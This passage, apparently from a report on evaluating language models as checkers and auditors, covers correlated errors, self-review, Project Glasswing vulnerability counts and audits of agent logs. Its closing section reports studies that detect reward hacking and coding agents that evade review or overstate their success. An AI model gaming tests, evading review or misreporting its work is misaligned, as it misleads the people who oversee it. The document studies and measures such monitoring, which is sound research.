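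The SemWeaver system guards against over-pruning by rejecting any edit that loses an existing warning on the buggy version. It also tries to repair checkers that flag nothing. Of the 39 checkers in the experiment, 24 flagged nothing in either the buggy or the repaired code. KNighter's loop repaired none of these, because it edits a checker only in response to warnings. SemWeaver got eight of them to flag the buggy version, but doing so also raised the number of warnings on repaired code from 73 to 123 across all the checkers. A single checker produced 73 of those 123.

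A fix for one error can also bring back an old one. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends keeping prompts under version control, running a full set of tests before each change goes live and regularly replacing the held-out examples. The log of past errors can provide many of these tests, but it should also include flags that the checker got right, because a checker that never flags anything would get a perfect score on a log of only false alarms.

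### When the standard changes

The people correcting a checker may change their minds about what counts as a defect. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar and colleagues (2024) watched nine practitioners build automatic checks for a model that picked out well-known people and organisations from tweets. The participants graded some of the model's answers, and the software chose the checks that best matched their grades.

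As they graded, several participants thought of new criteria or reinterpreted old ones, which Shankar and colleagues call criteria drift. Two participants had required every extracted name to be a proper noun, but after seeing more answers, they wanted to require only that most were. Another noticed that some answers contained "#Nike" and others "Nike", and had to decide whether names from hashtags were acceptable. One participant admitted to giving a bad grade just to be consistent with earlier grades.

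Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would have settled the criteria, because people were adapting them to whatever the model produced. Their study of nine people, in sessions of about an hour, can't show how often this happens, but it is a serious problem for anyone comparing rounds. In the running example, counting ordinary bugs as defects raised precision from 30% to 63% without any change to the checker. A team that revises its standard between rounds could easily think its new prompt caused an improvement like that. To avoid this mistake, the team has to relabel the old items and score both versions of the checker by the new standard.

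Later work treats correction as permanent maintenance. In *PromptOps*, Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026) use "judge drift" to mean that an unchanged judge comes to agree less with the people whose standard it is supposed to apply, for example because users have started asking different questions. They tested automatic prompt revision on streams of 500 turns from customer-service conversations. By default, the system could revise the prompt up to six times, at longer and longer intervals.

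Revising the prompt restored performance after Kleinkop and colleagues deliberately changed the mix of conversations. But no method or schedule was best in every setting, so a team can't simply copy another team's schedule. They also had human scores for every turn, whereas most teams would have to pay for enough labels to notice the drift.

### Asking for proof

The corrections so far try to improve the checker's judgement. A team can also require evidence that doesn't depend on that judgement.

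Developers at the Chinese technology company Tencent spend 10 to 20 minutes on each warning from its static analyser. In *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs*, Du, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested ways of filtering 433 of these warnings, of which 105 were real bugs. They used four models, all now old. Asking a model directly was 40% to 55% accurate. The best method used static analysis to find the conditions the program must satisfy to reach the suspected bug, then had the model reason about them. This was 93% or 94% accurate with every model.

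Even so, the filter kept only 75% to 88% of the real bugs, and the company expects at least 90%. With the running example's costs, reading all 433 warnings is worth 8,335. The most accurate version (94%) kept 79% of the real bugs and is worth about 7,850, so the team would do better without it. A 93% accurate version kept 88% and is worth about 8,650. It loses 13 real bugs and saves about 320 inspections, so using it makes sense only if a bug is worth less than about 25 inspections, or four to eight hours of work.

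Du and colleagues suggest replacing one of Tencent's two rounds of human review with the filter, which seems reasonable because a person would still look at the warnings. The warnings that every method got wrong came from functions with 96 more lines and 21 more conditions than average, so rewording the prompt is unlikely to help much with them.

In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) stopped letting the model make the decision. They describe a bug in an Android sound driver that an earlier model-based filter and human reviewers had dismissed. The code checks that a number is at most 16, then uses it as the limit of a loop that writes to a 16-element array. A very large negative number passes this check but can become 17 when the program shortens it from 64 bits to 32.

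Their system, EVIDENT, has a model write a harness, a small program that sets up everything needed to analyse the suspicious code. Numbers that an attacker could control must range over every value their type allows, so the model may not choose convenient inputs. Automatic checks then look for signs that the harness has narrowed those inputs or skipped part of the suspected route to the bug. Finally, a conventional program analyser examines all possible values. EVIDENT dismisses a warning only if the harness passes the checks and the analyser rules out the error.

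They tested it on 200 real warnings about Android drivers, 40 of them confirmed bugs. They compared it with BugLens, an earlier model-based filter, and with OpenAI's coding agent Codex, which could search the whole kernel source. One version of Codex also had instructions to be cautious and keep a warning when in doubt. All used GPT-5.5:

| Filter | False alarms removed, of 160 | Real bugs removed, of 40 | Accuracy | Value at the running example's costs |
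|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 20% | 3,000 |
| Codex | 124 | 18 | 73% | 1,910 |
| Codex with cautious instructions | 123 | 11 | 76% | 2,570 |
| BugLens | 127 | 14 | 76.5% | 2,305 |
| EVIDENT | 102 | 0 | 71% | 3,510 |

The cautious instructions were a good prompt fix, because they stopped Codex from dismissing seven real bugs and let through only one extra false alarm. But Codex still dismissed more than a quarter of the real bugs. EVIDENT was the least accurate of the four filters, but at the assumed value of a bug, it is the only one that beats having no filter. Cautious Codex would be the better choice only if a bug were worth less than about three readings.

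Li and colleagues also relaxed EVIDENT's rules to see which ones mattered. When the model could choose the input values and nothing checked the harness, the system dismissed nine real bugs. With the full range of inputs but still no checks on the harness, it dismissed one real bug. When GPT-5.5 made the final decision after seeing the analyser's results, it dismissed four real bugs and removed fewer false alarms than the analyser alone.

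Losing none of the 40 bugs is encouraging, but by the 3/*n* rule the true loss rate could still be as high as 7.5%. Li and colleagues also developed their checks on harnesses for the same 200 warnings, though with a different model, so a test on new warnings would be more convincing. The approach also needs an analyser that can settle the question, and nobody has one for confusing comments or badly designed interfaces.

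EVIDENT requires proof before dismissing a warning. A team can instead require proof before reporting one, by asking the checker for a test that makes the program fail. This carries the opposite risk, because the team would discard a warning about a real bug that is hard to reproduce, which EVIDENT would keep.

Suppose the running example's checker can reproduce 30 of its 40 true flags and none of the false ones, and that reading a flag with a working test takes effort worth 0.5 instead of 5. Reporting only those 30 flags gives a precision of 100% and a value of 2,985, less than the original 3,325. Reporting everything, with the reproduced flags marked, is worth 3,460. Requiring proof makes more sense when false flags are dangerous. If a tenth of them lead to harmful changes, reporting only the reproduced flags is still worth 2,985, while reporting everything is worth 2,510.

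### When to stop

Further rounds can add at most 1,425 on the running example's items, because a perfect checker would be worth 4,750, only that much more than the existing one. Removing every false alarm would add 475, and catching the ten missed defects would add 950. Since reading a sample of 173 passed items costs 865, a round of correction will usually pay for itself only if the team plans to check many more batches. A team with one batch should probably just read the flags.

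It helps to set a stopping rule before starting, because there is always another prompt to try. SemWeaver stops when a checker flags the buggy code but not the repaired code, after three working edits in a row bring no improvement, after three unusable attempts in a row, or when its budget runs out. A team could stop after two or three rounds with no gain in value on fresh items.

A single round is weak evidence, though, whether it fails or succeeds. Yi and colleagues repeated some of their repairs from the same starting point. One checker gave two warnings on repaired code after the first attempt, three after the second and 27 after the third.

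A team should discard a checker if, on fresh items, it flags good items as often as defective ones, or if no threshold makes its flags worth the time they take. The team should also discard it if a simpler checker is worth more, or if corrections keep breaking cases it used to get right. The team should keep the labelled items and the error log to test any replacement.

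## Whether a second model adds an independent check

A team with too many false flags might have a second model review the flags before a person reads them. How much this helps depends on whether the two models make the same mistakes. Their errors are independent if one model is equally likely to be wrong about an item whether or not the other is. Two accurate models can have independent errors and still agree on most items, because both are usually right.

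Suppose the second model, tested on its own, flags 90% of defective items and 20% of sound ones. If its errors are independent of the first checker's, the same rates apply to the 135 items flagged in the running example. The second model keeps 36 of the 40 true flags and 19 of the 95 false ones, and precision rises from 30% to 65%. But the sound items that the first checker flagged probably look more suspicious than most, so the second model may flag more than 20% of them. If it flags half, precision rises only to 43%.

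| Second model | True flags left | False flags left | Precision | Value | Value if a tenth of false flags cause a change that costs 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 95 | 30% | 3,325 | 2,375 |
| Keeps 20% of false flags | 36 | 19 | 65% | 3,325 | 3,135 |
| Keeps half of them | 36 | 47.5 | 43% | about 3,180 | about 2,710 |
| Keeps all of them | 36 | 95 | 27% | 2,945 | 1,995 |

Even the independent filter has no net benefit if false flags only waste time, because the four true flags it loses are worth as much as the reading time it saves. It is worth using if false flags lead to harmful changes, even when half of the false flags get past it.

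The second model could also read the 865 items that the first checker passed. If its errors were independent of the first checker's, it would find nine of the ten missed defects but raise 171 more false flags. Reading all 180 flags would cost 900, which is what the nine defects are worth. If the two models tend to miss the same defects, the second would find fewer than nine, and reading its flags would cost more than those defects are worth.

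Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models accept the same false claim. If they accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors, the joint rate is

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

A false flag is a false claim that an item is defective, so the formula applies here. With rates of 10% and 20%, the first term is 2% of the sound items, or 19 flags. A correlation of 0.25 adds another 3%, which brings the total to 5%, half of the first checker's false flags. Gorbett and colleagues measured roughly the same average correlation between the yes-or-no answers of 15 open-weight models. Their claims concerned simple facts, short texts and film reviews, so the figure is only a rough guide to other kinds of checking, but 43% looks more realistic than 65%.

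### Running the same model again

Voting over repeated runs removes only the errors that vary between runs. Suppose that 45 of the 95 false flags are on sound items that the checker always flags, and the other 50 come from 250 sound items that it each flags a fifth of the time. If the team keeps only flags that appear in at least two of three runs, about 71 false flags remain. Requiring a majority of eleven runs leaves about 48, and adding more runs cannot reduce the number below 45.

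Errors that persist when a model is asked again can be a large share of the total. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, had models answer each question 50 times. In one set of results on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, the repeated answers were highly consistent 77% of the time, and 48% of those consistent answers were wrong. Models from different companies also shared confident errors more often than their error rates alone would predict.

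Extra review passes can find fewer errors than a single pass. In *Cross-Context Review* (2026), a model that reviewed its work twice in the same session found a smaller share of every type of error than one that reviewed it once. A review in a fresh session, without the context in which the work was written, did about as well as a single review in the original session. In *The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review* (2026), a five-stage review of design documents found 44.9% of the seeded defects, while one review by a fresh model found 50.4%.

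### The circularity objection

Many people distrust the whole idea of one model checking another. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. The checker resembles the author, because both are language models that learned from similar text.
2. It therefore makes the same mistakes as the author.
3. Its approval therefore carries no information.

The same argument applies to a second model that reviews a first model's flags.

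Models often make the same mistakes, even when different companies make them. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked at pairs of models that had both answered a multiple-choice question wrongly. Across 71 models on one leaderboard, the two chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Across 349 models on another, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. These comparisons somewhat overstate the resemblance, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others to anyone. Models agreed more when they shared a developer or an architecture, but also when they were more accurate. Using the best model from each of two companies may therefore provide less independence than it seems to.

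But resembling the author doesn't mean making all the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate to each other. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39. For *k* judges with average correlation *φ*, the number of independent votes that would be equally informative is

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) *φ*)

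Nine judges were therefore worth about 2.2 independent votes, and adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise this above 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas we would expect fewer than one such item if their errors were independent. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member was right 71.8% of the time. An answer counted as wrong if it disagreed with the majority of 100 people. Those people often disagreed with one another, so some of the shared errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences.

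In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) found that all 67 models in the study got the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems wrong. A vote among those models could have been right on at most 94.8% of the problems, because no model gave the right answer to the other 17.

The objection is weakest where it concludes that shared mistakes make a second model's approval worthless. They are a good reason to discount that approval, but not to ignore it. The approval would carry no information only if the second model kept 90% of the running example's false flags, the same share as it keeps of the true ones. If it keeps 50% of the false flags, its approval still multiplies the odds of a defect by 0.9/0.5, or 1.8, compared with 4.5 if its errors were independent. Even Kohli's highly correlated judges were right 90.9% of the time when they were unanimous.

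### Two replies

A common reply is that finding a fault can be easier than avoiding one. Someone who couldn't solve a Sudoku puzzle can still see that a finished grid has two sevens in one row. A model reviewing a flag has an even narrower job, since it only has to test one claim.

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) used 37 models and nine sets of problems to measure how much accuracy would improve if one model kept producing answers until a checker accepted one. Mathematical and logical problems benefited most. Models gained least from checking their own answers, more from checking those of related models, and most from checking those of unrelated ones. Stronger models were also more likely to accept a wrong answer from themselves or their own family. One possible reason is that newer models already check their work as they solve a problem. Qwen3 models did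 so in 96% of their answers and Llama 3 models in only 1% or 2%, so a newer model may have already corrected the errors it can notice. The case for adding a check is therefore weakest when a model reviews its own work, which is where people most want to use one. A reviewer that uses the same model as the code's author, as OpenAI's does, needs some other advantage, such as being able to run the code.

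People can measure a checker's error rate whatever its origin, and this is the better reply to the charge that checking one language model with another is circular. Ravikumar used a language model to judge whether recommended items existed, and answered the charge by comparing the judge with human labels and reporting the errors that remained. The judge underestimated the share of real items by four percentage points. It came from the same company as one of the four models it judged, but its bias was almost the same for that model's output as for the others'.

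To evaluate a second check, though, a team needs to label items the first checker flagged. It can't infer how many of the first checker's false flags the second model will keep from that model's 20% false positive rate on ordinary sound items. Out of 30 false flags, the second model should keep about six if its errors are independent of the first checker's, and about 15 if it wrongly flags half of them. That difference is large enough to detect in a sample this small.

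### Models judging their own work

Several studies report that models judge their own output too leniently. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, had 12 models judge whether programs would pass particular tests, then compared the verdicts with the actual test results. For each judge, they divided the share of failures it wrongly passed in its own programs by the same share for unrelated models' programs. The ratio was about 1.7 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 20 for GPT-5, though several judges showed no clear bias. GPT-5's verdicts were 97% correct overall, so its ratio is probably high because the divisor was very small. On a different task, a majority vote of judges from five model families reduced the bias but didn't remove it.

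A model may favour its own answers without recognising them, because a model that fails a question may be unable to tell good answers to it from bad ones. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. Judges preferred the substitute almost as often. Their preference for the substitute accounted for an average of 89.6% of the self-preference in the four earlier studies the team repeated, and about half of the earlier results were no longer statistically significant.

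A model reviewing its own work approves its own mistakes whether the cause is self-recognition or the difficulty of the problems, so the cause matters little to a team that has already settled on self-review. It matters more to a team choosing a different reviewer. Any unrelated model will help if the cause is self-recognition, but if the cause is difficulty, the team needs a model that can solve the problems the original model couldn't.

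A model can also reject too many of its own correct answers. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (Tanveer, 2026), Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite solved 52 of 100 olympiad problems correctly. When it reviewed its own answers, it caught 85% of the wrong ones but also rejected 18 of the 52 right ones. A reviewer from another model family, gpt-oss-20b, caught 56% of the wrong answers and rejected only one right one. In this report's terms, self-review had a precision of 69% and the other reviewer 96%. After one round of revision, accuracy was 58% with self-review and 64% with the other reviewer. Because the comparison covers only one pair of models, it can't show whether the second reviewer did better because it came from a different family or because it was more cautious about rejecting answers.

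### Deferring to another tool

A second model's errors also become less independent if it sees the first checker's output and believes it. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, studied this with a program that lists the risky operations in a piece of code and notes which safety checks protect each one. They asked models whether the code was vulnerable, sometimes giving them falsified notes. These notes listed either a missing safety check as present (a false assurance) or an existing one as missing (a false alarm). The models could have refuted either kind by reading the code.

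False assurances did much more harm than false alarms. DeepSeek's chat model found 75% of the vulnerable functions with true notes but 64% with false assurances, and two other models lost 19 points. False alarms didn't significantly reduce the accuracy of any of the 11 model configurations. They increased the share of repaired functions that the chat model correctly cleared from 67% to 79%. In seven models tested later to confirm the pattern, false assurances moved verdicts 11 points towards "safe" on average, while false alarms moved them 6 points away from "vulnerable".

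The chat model disputed 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances. When Liu and Gao asked it to verify each claim separately, it refuted 79% of the false alarms and 76% of the false assurances, so it could spot most of both kinds. They suggest that an alarm prompts the model to look for the supposedly missing safety check, which it then finds, whereas an assurance gives it a reason to stop looking.

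This is fairly good news for a team that uses a second model to filter flags, because flags are alarms, but bad news for a team that tells the second model which items the first checker passed. Rewording the prompt to present assurances as unverified claims seemed to help at first, raising detection from 64% to 82%, but on new code detection rose only from 38% to 45%, which could have been chance. Verifying the claims in a separate step, then showing the chat model which ones the code contradicted, raised its detection from 54% to 66% on unseen code. Another model improved by half as much, which could also have been chance.

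Models don't always defer. In *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (2026), models acting as judges in court cases adopted an error that the researchers had planted in a lawyer's argument in only 2.9% of 3,832 rulings. But they explicitly corrected it in 9%, or 25% when the prompt said this was their duty, so they left most of the errors unreported.

### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Two models can both flag an item as defective without identifying the same defect, or any real one. *Beyond True or False* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared ten models' explanations of security bugs with the real causes and found that 30.3% of correct verdicts rested on wrong reasoning. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly classified a function as vulnerable but attributed the flaw to a harmless line and described the faulty line as "good practice". A developer who followed this explanation would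 probably have left the bug in place. If the same share of the running example's 36 surviving true flags had the wrong explanation, about 25 would lead a reader to the real problem.

*Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (Hu, Ahir and colleagues, 2026) applied a stricter standard and found fabricated or unverifiable claims in about 60% of correct verdicts. These flaws were as common in correct verdicts as in incorrect ones. A second model that read the explanations as ordinary prose often missed the flaws. In one example, an outdated comment wrongly said that a function removed an entry from memory, which misled both the original model and its judge.

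A team that treats agreement between two models as confirmation should therefore require both to identify the same fault in the same place. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) applies a similar rule to answers that cite outdated documents, counting a fault as caught only if the judge identifies the outdated document and reports that a newer one has replaced it.

### Making a second check more independent

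Choosing a second model from another family helps, but less than people tend to assume. When Gorbett and colleagues read models' judgements from their internal activity, the correlation between two models' errors was 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them. With the running example's error rates, that difference would raise precision from 37% to 43%. Halving the second model's false positive rate, from 20% to 10%, would raise it further, to 53%. In Gorbett and colleagues' data, both models accepted 9.8% of false claims when they came from the same family and 8.9% when they came from different families. With another way of reading the models, the share was slightly higher across families. It ranged from 0.5% to 29% between individual pairs, so testing a particular pair is much more informative than checking who made the models.

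Hiding the first verdict from the second model is easy and prevents direct deference, but it can't remove mistakes that both models would make anyway. Liu and Gao had the model reach a verdict before seeing any notes, then reconsider after reading them. This made true notes more useful, but improved detection by only about five points when the notes contained false assurances.

A second check probably helps more when it uses different evidence from the first. Hu and colleagues had models record each point where a program reserves, releases or uses memory, so that ordinary software could compare most of these claims with the code. This exposed 87% of the reasoning errors that a model reading free-form explanations had missed. *PaperAnchor* (2026) tested ways of checking numbers that AI agents had added to or changed in scientific papers. Looking the numbers up among stored results caught one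 of 13 errors, because most of the new numbers came from fresh calculations. Recalculating them from the data caught 12. A model auditing the numbers also found most of the errors that people had found, but it missed different ones than recalculation did, so using both would catch more than either alone. A team that can add only one more check should usually choose one that recalculates a result or runs the program, rather than another model that reads the same text.

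## How far to trust an audit written by a model

An audit is a report that lists findings about a body of work for people to read. When a model writes one, the reader usually gets confident prose and a few totals, but not the labelled samples that would show how good the checker is. The audit contains claims about single items, often adds totals and trends, and implies that the items it doesn't mention are sound. It can be reliable about single items and still be badly wrong about the totals or the items it leaves out.

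### Findings, totals and silence

Suppose a model's findings are right 83% of the time and its audit lists 20 of them. If the errors are independent, the chance that the whole list is right is 0.83^20, or about 2%, but the chance that at least 13 findings are right is 99%. Someone who discards an audit after finding one mistake would discard nearly every audit this model writes, along with many true findings. In practice errors tend to cluster, for example when a model misreads one file and bases five findings on it, so flawless lists and very bad ones are both more common than they would be if errors were independent.

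Totals are easier to get wrong. The running example's checker flags 135 of 1,000 items when 50 are defective. If it flags 170 of the next 1,000 and its error rates haven't changed, the usual correction gives 100 defective items, twice as many as before. But the checker would also flag 170 items if only 50 were defective and its false positive rate had risen from 10% to 13.7%. The flag count is the same in both cases, so a trend is evidence about the items only if the checker's error rates are the same for both batches.

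In the running example, an item that passes the check has about a 1.2% chance of being defective, down from 5% before the check. That may be low enough for a single item, but a program built from 100 passed components has about a 70% chance of including at least one defective one.

### Audits of research papers

In May 2025, models were poor at finding serious errors in papers. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* introduced SPOT, a set of 83 published papers containing 91 known errors, each serious enough to lead to a correction or retraction. The best model, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1% of the errors with a precision of 6.1%, and the others scored near zero. When run eight times, models rarely found the same errors again.

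Those two rates imply that o3 raised roughly 315 flags, just under four per paper, of which about 19 matched a known error. Some of the others may have pointed to real mistakes that nobody had recorded, so the true precision may have been higher.

Planting errors avoids some of this uncertainty. In *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) had two models alter recent machine-learning papers so that a central claim no longer held, producing 713 paper-error pairs. They then asked five models to rank the passages most likely to contain an error. GPT-5 did best, with the planted error in its top three passages 19.2% of the time and in its top ten 39.1% of the time.

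Someone who reads the top three passages in each paper reads about 16 passages for every planted error found. Reading the next seven takes about 35 readings for each additional error. If a caught error is worth 20 readings, as in the running example, only the top three are worth reading. But every paper in this test contained a serious error. If only one paper in ten did, even the top three would require about 156 readings per error, which would be worthwhile only if catching a fatal flaw were worth far more than 20 readings.

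In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) looked for objective mistakes of any size, such as a faulty derivation or a number in the text that contradicts a table. Their checker used GPT-5 to list possible mistakes, then again to remove false positives and mark the mistakes that might affect a paper's results. They ran it on 2,500 papers from three leading AI venues for less than 50 cents each. It reported an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper, and at least one in 99.2% of papers.

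To measure precision, the researchers reviewed all 316 flags in 60 papers and confirmed 263, or 83.2%. A typical paper has about five flags, and at that rate all five will be right 40% of the time. Many of the false flags came from unusual notation or from errors in converting the PDF to text. In one case the conversion dropped a square root, and the checker reported the paper's correct formula as wrong. A reader who opens the original paper can dismiss such a flag quickly.

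The 83.2% figure may not hold for all 2,500 papers. The researchers drew the 60 papers only from those with at least one potentially serious flag, and these had more flags than average. The people who judged the flags had also built the checker, and they started from its claims instead of reading the papers first.

To measure recall, Bianchi and colleagues planted 90 mistakes in copies of five of their own papers, and the checker found 60% of them. That is higher than GPT-5's 39.1% in the test by Xi and colleagues, probably partly because the planted mistakes included simple slips such as miscalculations, while Xi and colleagues filtered out trivial errors.

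Precision depends just as much on the test. Some of the difference between 6.1% in May and 83.2% in December is probably progress, but SPOT counts only errors that had already led to a correction or retraction, while Bianchi and colleagues count any mistake that a reader confirms. All three tests used models from 2025, so they are a poor guide to how much a current model would find.

### Whether papers are getting worse

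Bianchi and colleagues also report that mistakes are becoming more common. The average for papers at the NeurIPS conference rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025, an increase of 55%. But these are counts of flags. Estimating the number of mistakes means removing the false flags and adding the mistakes that the checker missed:

mistakes per paper = flags per paper × precision / sensitivity

With a precision of 83.2% and a sensitivity of 60%, the averages become 5.3 and 8.2. The increase is still 55%, because both years have the same correction. That is the weak point, since the researchers measured precision and sensitivity for all years together. If the rates differed between years, the whole increase could come from the checker:

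| What could produce the increase by itself | 2021 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| A rise in sensitivity | 47% | 73% |
| A fall in precision | 83% | 54% |
| A smaller fall in precision, together with | 88% | 76% |
| a smaller rise in sensitivity | 52% | 70% |

NeurIPS only began requiring appendices in the main file in 2024, so later files contain more text, which could account for some of the rise in mistakes. Bianchi and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on the first ten pages of each paper. The number of mistakes still rose, so appendices can't be the whole explanation.

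Unfamiliar material could be another cause. The checker sometimes mistakes unusual notation for an error, and GPT-5's training data ends in September 2024, according to Xi and colleagues, before the 2025 papers appeared. Citation checkers had similar trouble with newer papers in the HALLMARK benchmark. But unfamiliarity would mostly affect the last year, and Bianchi and colleagues describe the growth as steady. They also found smaller increases at two other venues. Papers may well be getting worse, but the 55% shouldn't be treated as a measurement of how much.

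A fairly small study could test this. Checking about 40 random flags from 2021 and 40 from 2025 would give an 80% chance of detecting a fall in precision from 83% to 54%. Planting about 50 errors in papers from each year would give the same chance of detecting a rise in sensitivity from 47% to 73%. Detecting the smaller changes in the table would take about 160 flags and 110 planted errors per year.

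### What a clean result means

A pass multiplies the odds of a defect by (1 − *s*)/(1 − *f*), where *s* is the sensitivity and *f* the false positive rate. The checker's sensitivity to the defect in question therefore matters most. The next table keeps the running example's base rate of 5% and false positive rate of 10%, and borrows some sensitivities from the tests on papers:

| Sensitivity | Where the figure comes from | Risk left in a passed item | Defects needed for a 95% chance of at least one true flag |
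|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | The running example | 1.2% | 2 |
| 60% | GPT-5 on mistakes planted by Bianchi and colleagues | 2.3% | 4 |
| 39% | GPT-5's top ten passages in the test by Xi and colleagues | 3.4% | 7 |
| 21% | o3 on SPOT | 4.4% | 13 |

With a sensitivity of 21%, a pass hardly changes the risk. The last column covers audits that report no true defects. A checker that finds 80% of defects would rarely miss both defects when there are two, but one that finds 21% could miss all of them when there are ten. These numbers hold only if the checker misses defects independently. If all ten are of a kind it can't recognise, it will miss them all, however high its average sensitivity is.

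An empty audit can also mean that the checker failed. The checker in the running example raises about 100 false flags on 1,000 sound items, so if it reported nothing, the most likely explanation would be that it hadn't run properly. Readers also need to know what the checker didn't examine. Bianchi and colleagues, for example, left out papers larger than 10 megabytes, so their results give no direct evidence about those papers.

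How items are chosen for an audit can also create blind spots. Stanford University's *Researchers work to squash 'fantastic bugs' hidden in AI benchmarks* describes an audit of tests that developers use to compare AI models. Sanmi Koyejo and Sang Truong used statistics to find questions that unusually many models got wrong, then had a language model assess them and explain which ones people should review. Across nine benchmarks, 84% of the flagged questions were flawed. One benchmark accepted "$5" but marked "5 dollars" wrong.

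Flaws like this can change a model's ranking substantially. DeepSeek-R1 rose from third-lowest place to second after one benchmark was revised. But a method that starts from questions where models fail is likely to miss an error in the answer key when most models give the same wrong answer. The 84% figure is a good reason to review the flagged questions, but it isn't evidence that the others are sound.

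### Project Glasswing

The largest public example of a model's audit is Anthropic's search for vulnerabilities in open-source software, part of a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from May, reports that Claude Mythos Preview had listed 23,019 possible vulnerabilities in more than 1,000 projects and rated 6,202 of them as high or critical severity. Six outside security firms, and occasionally Anthropic itself, had assessed 1,752 of those 6,202:

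| Result | Findings | Share of those assessed |
|---|---|---|
| Real vulnerability | 1,587 | 90.6% |
| Real, and of high or critical severity | 1,094 | 62.4% |

Nine in ten of the vulnerabilities the model reported were real, but it overstated the severity of almost a third of those. Curl's maintainers also received reports that overstated the severity of ordinary bugs.

Anthropic then applied the 62.4% to all 6,202 findings and estimated that the model had found nearly 3,900 serious vulnerabilities. If the 1,752 findings the firms assessed were a random sample, the sampling error would be only about two percentage points. But Anthropic doesn't describe the sample as random. If the firms confirmed the other 4,450 findings at half that rate, the total would be about 2,500. A random sample of just 100 findings would have a sampling error of about ten points, but it would leave much less doubt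 about whether the result applied to the rest.

In November, a public dashboard from Anthropic (2026) listed 37,966 candidates from several Claude models. The outside firms had reviewed 6,376 and judged 6,009 (94.2%) valid. That rate may not apply to the other 31,590, because the process gives priority to findings of high and critical severity.

The rate also depends on a broad definition of a valid finding. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that it includes duplicates and bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix. That definition is reasonable for judging whether a finding describes a real bug, but the 6,009 valid findings may describe fewer than 6,009 separate bugs, and they don't imply 6,009 repairs. Anthropic had reported 5,087 findings to maintainers by then, 3,225 of them without review by an outside firm, and knew of 629 patches. It calls patches a more reliable measure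 than the firms' verdicts, though a slow one.

Critics can misuse totals too. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) contrasts 37,966 "reported findings" with 217 fixes. However, the 37,966 are candidates counted before any review, and the 217 comes from entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, while the dashboard counts 629 patches. Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) compares the criticism with Anthropic's figures and concludes that some of it is correct and some rests on a misreading.

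VulnCheck's claim about duplicates is better supported. It counted two ledger entries marked as duplicates in September and 1,670 in November. Anthropic acknowledges that many findings it had reported to maintainers duplicated its other findings, and it lowered three of its totals in November. The earlier totals were too high even though the duplicated bugs may all have been real.

Another complaint is that outsiders can't check most of the findings. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) objected in June that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was asking for trust instead of releasing details. Anthropic has a good reason to withhold them, since publishing an unpatched vulnerability helps attackers. As a partial remedy, it publishes a cryptographic hash of each finding it has reported or plans to report. A hash is a short code computed from the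 text that changes if the text does, so anyone can later verify that Anthropic didn't rewrite the finding, though not that the finding was correct.

### Audits of agent logs

Logs of AI agents are harder to audit than single answers, because the evidence may be spread over hundreds of steps. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can recognise reward hacking (satisfying a test or score without doing the intended task). On 5,021 examples from six sources, the best models were right more than 93% of the time. But the four strongest models with complete results were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate on the two sources made up of long tool-using sessions, and the share of hacks they caught fell by about 25 to 28 points.

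The two groups of sources differ in many ways, so length and tool use may not be the cause of the drop. Whatever the cause, if the running example's checker lost 25 points of sensitivity, the chance that a passed item contains an error would more than double, from 1.2% to 2.6%.

Other researchers had a model judge 8,600 real sessions in which people worked with coding agents. In the public part of the collection, it flagged 1.9% of sessions for agents severely evading review and 1.8% for agents severely overstating their success. At rates this low, more than half of the flags would be false if the judge wrongly flagged one sound session in 100. The researchers tried to prevent this by rewriting their rubrics after reading flagged cases and by having a second model argue against every severe flag.

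Even if every flag is correct, the 1.9% is hard to apply elsewhere. Almost half of the severe cases of evasion came from a single user, possibly because that user had set explicit review rules that agents could break. The models also worked on different tasks, so the researchers warn against ranking them by these results. The judge had more trouble with omissions, such as an agent never launching a required review, because it had to search a whole session to confirm that something hadn't happened.

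A full investigation is harder still, because the model has to decide what is worth reporting. In another test, twelve models received records of a message board that OpenAI's agents had set up on a German wiki. Each wrote a report of up to 3,000 words, which a grader compared with one by human investigators. The best model, Claude Opus 5, averaged 51.5% on a score based mostly on how many of the investigators' findings its report covered, although an older model took over during several of its runs.

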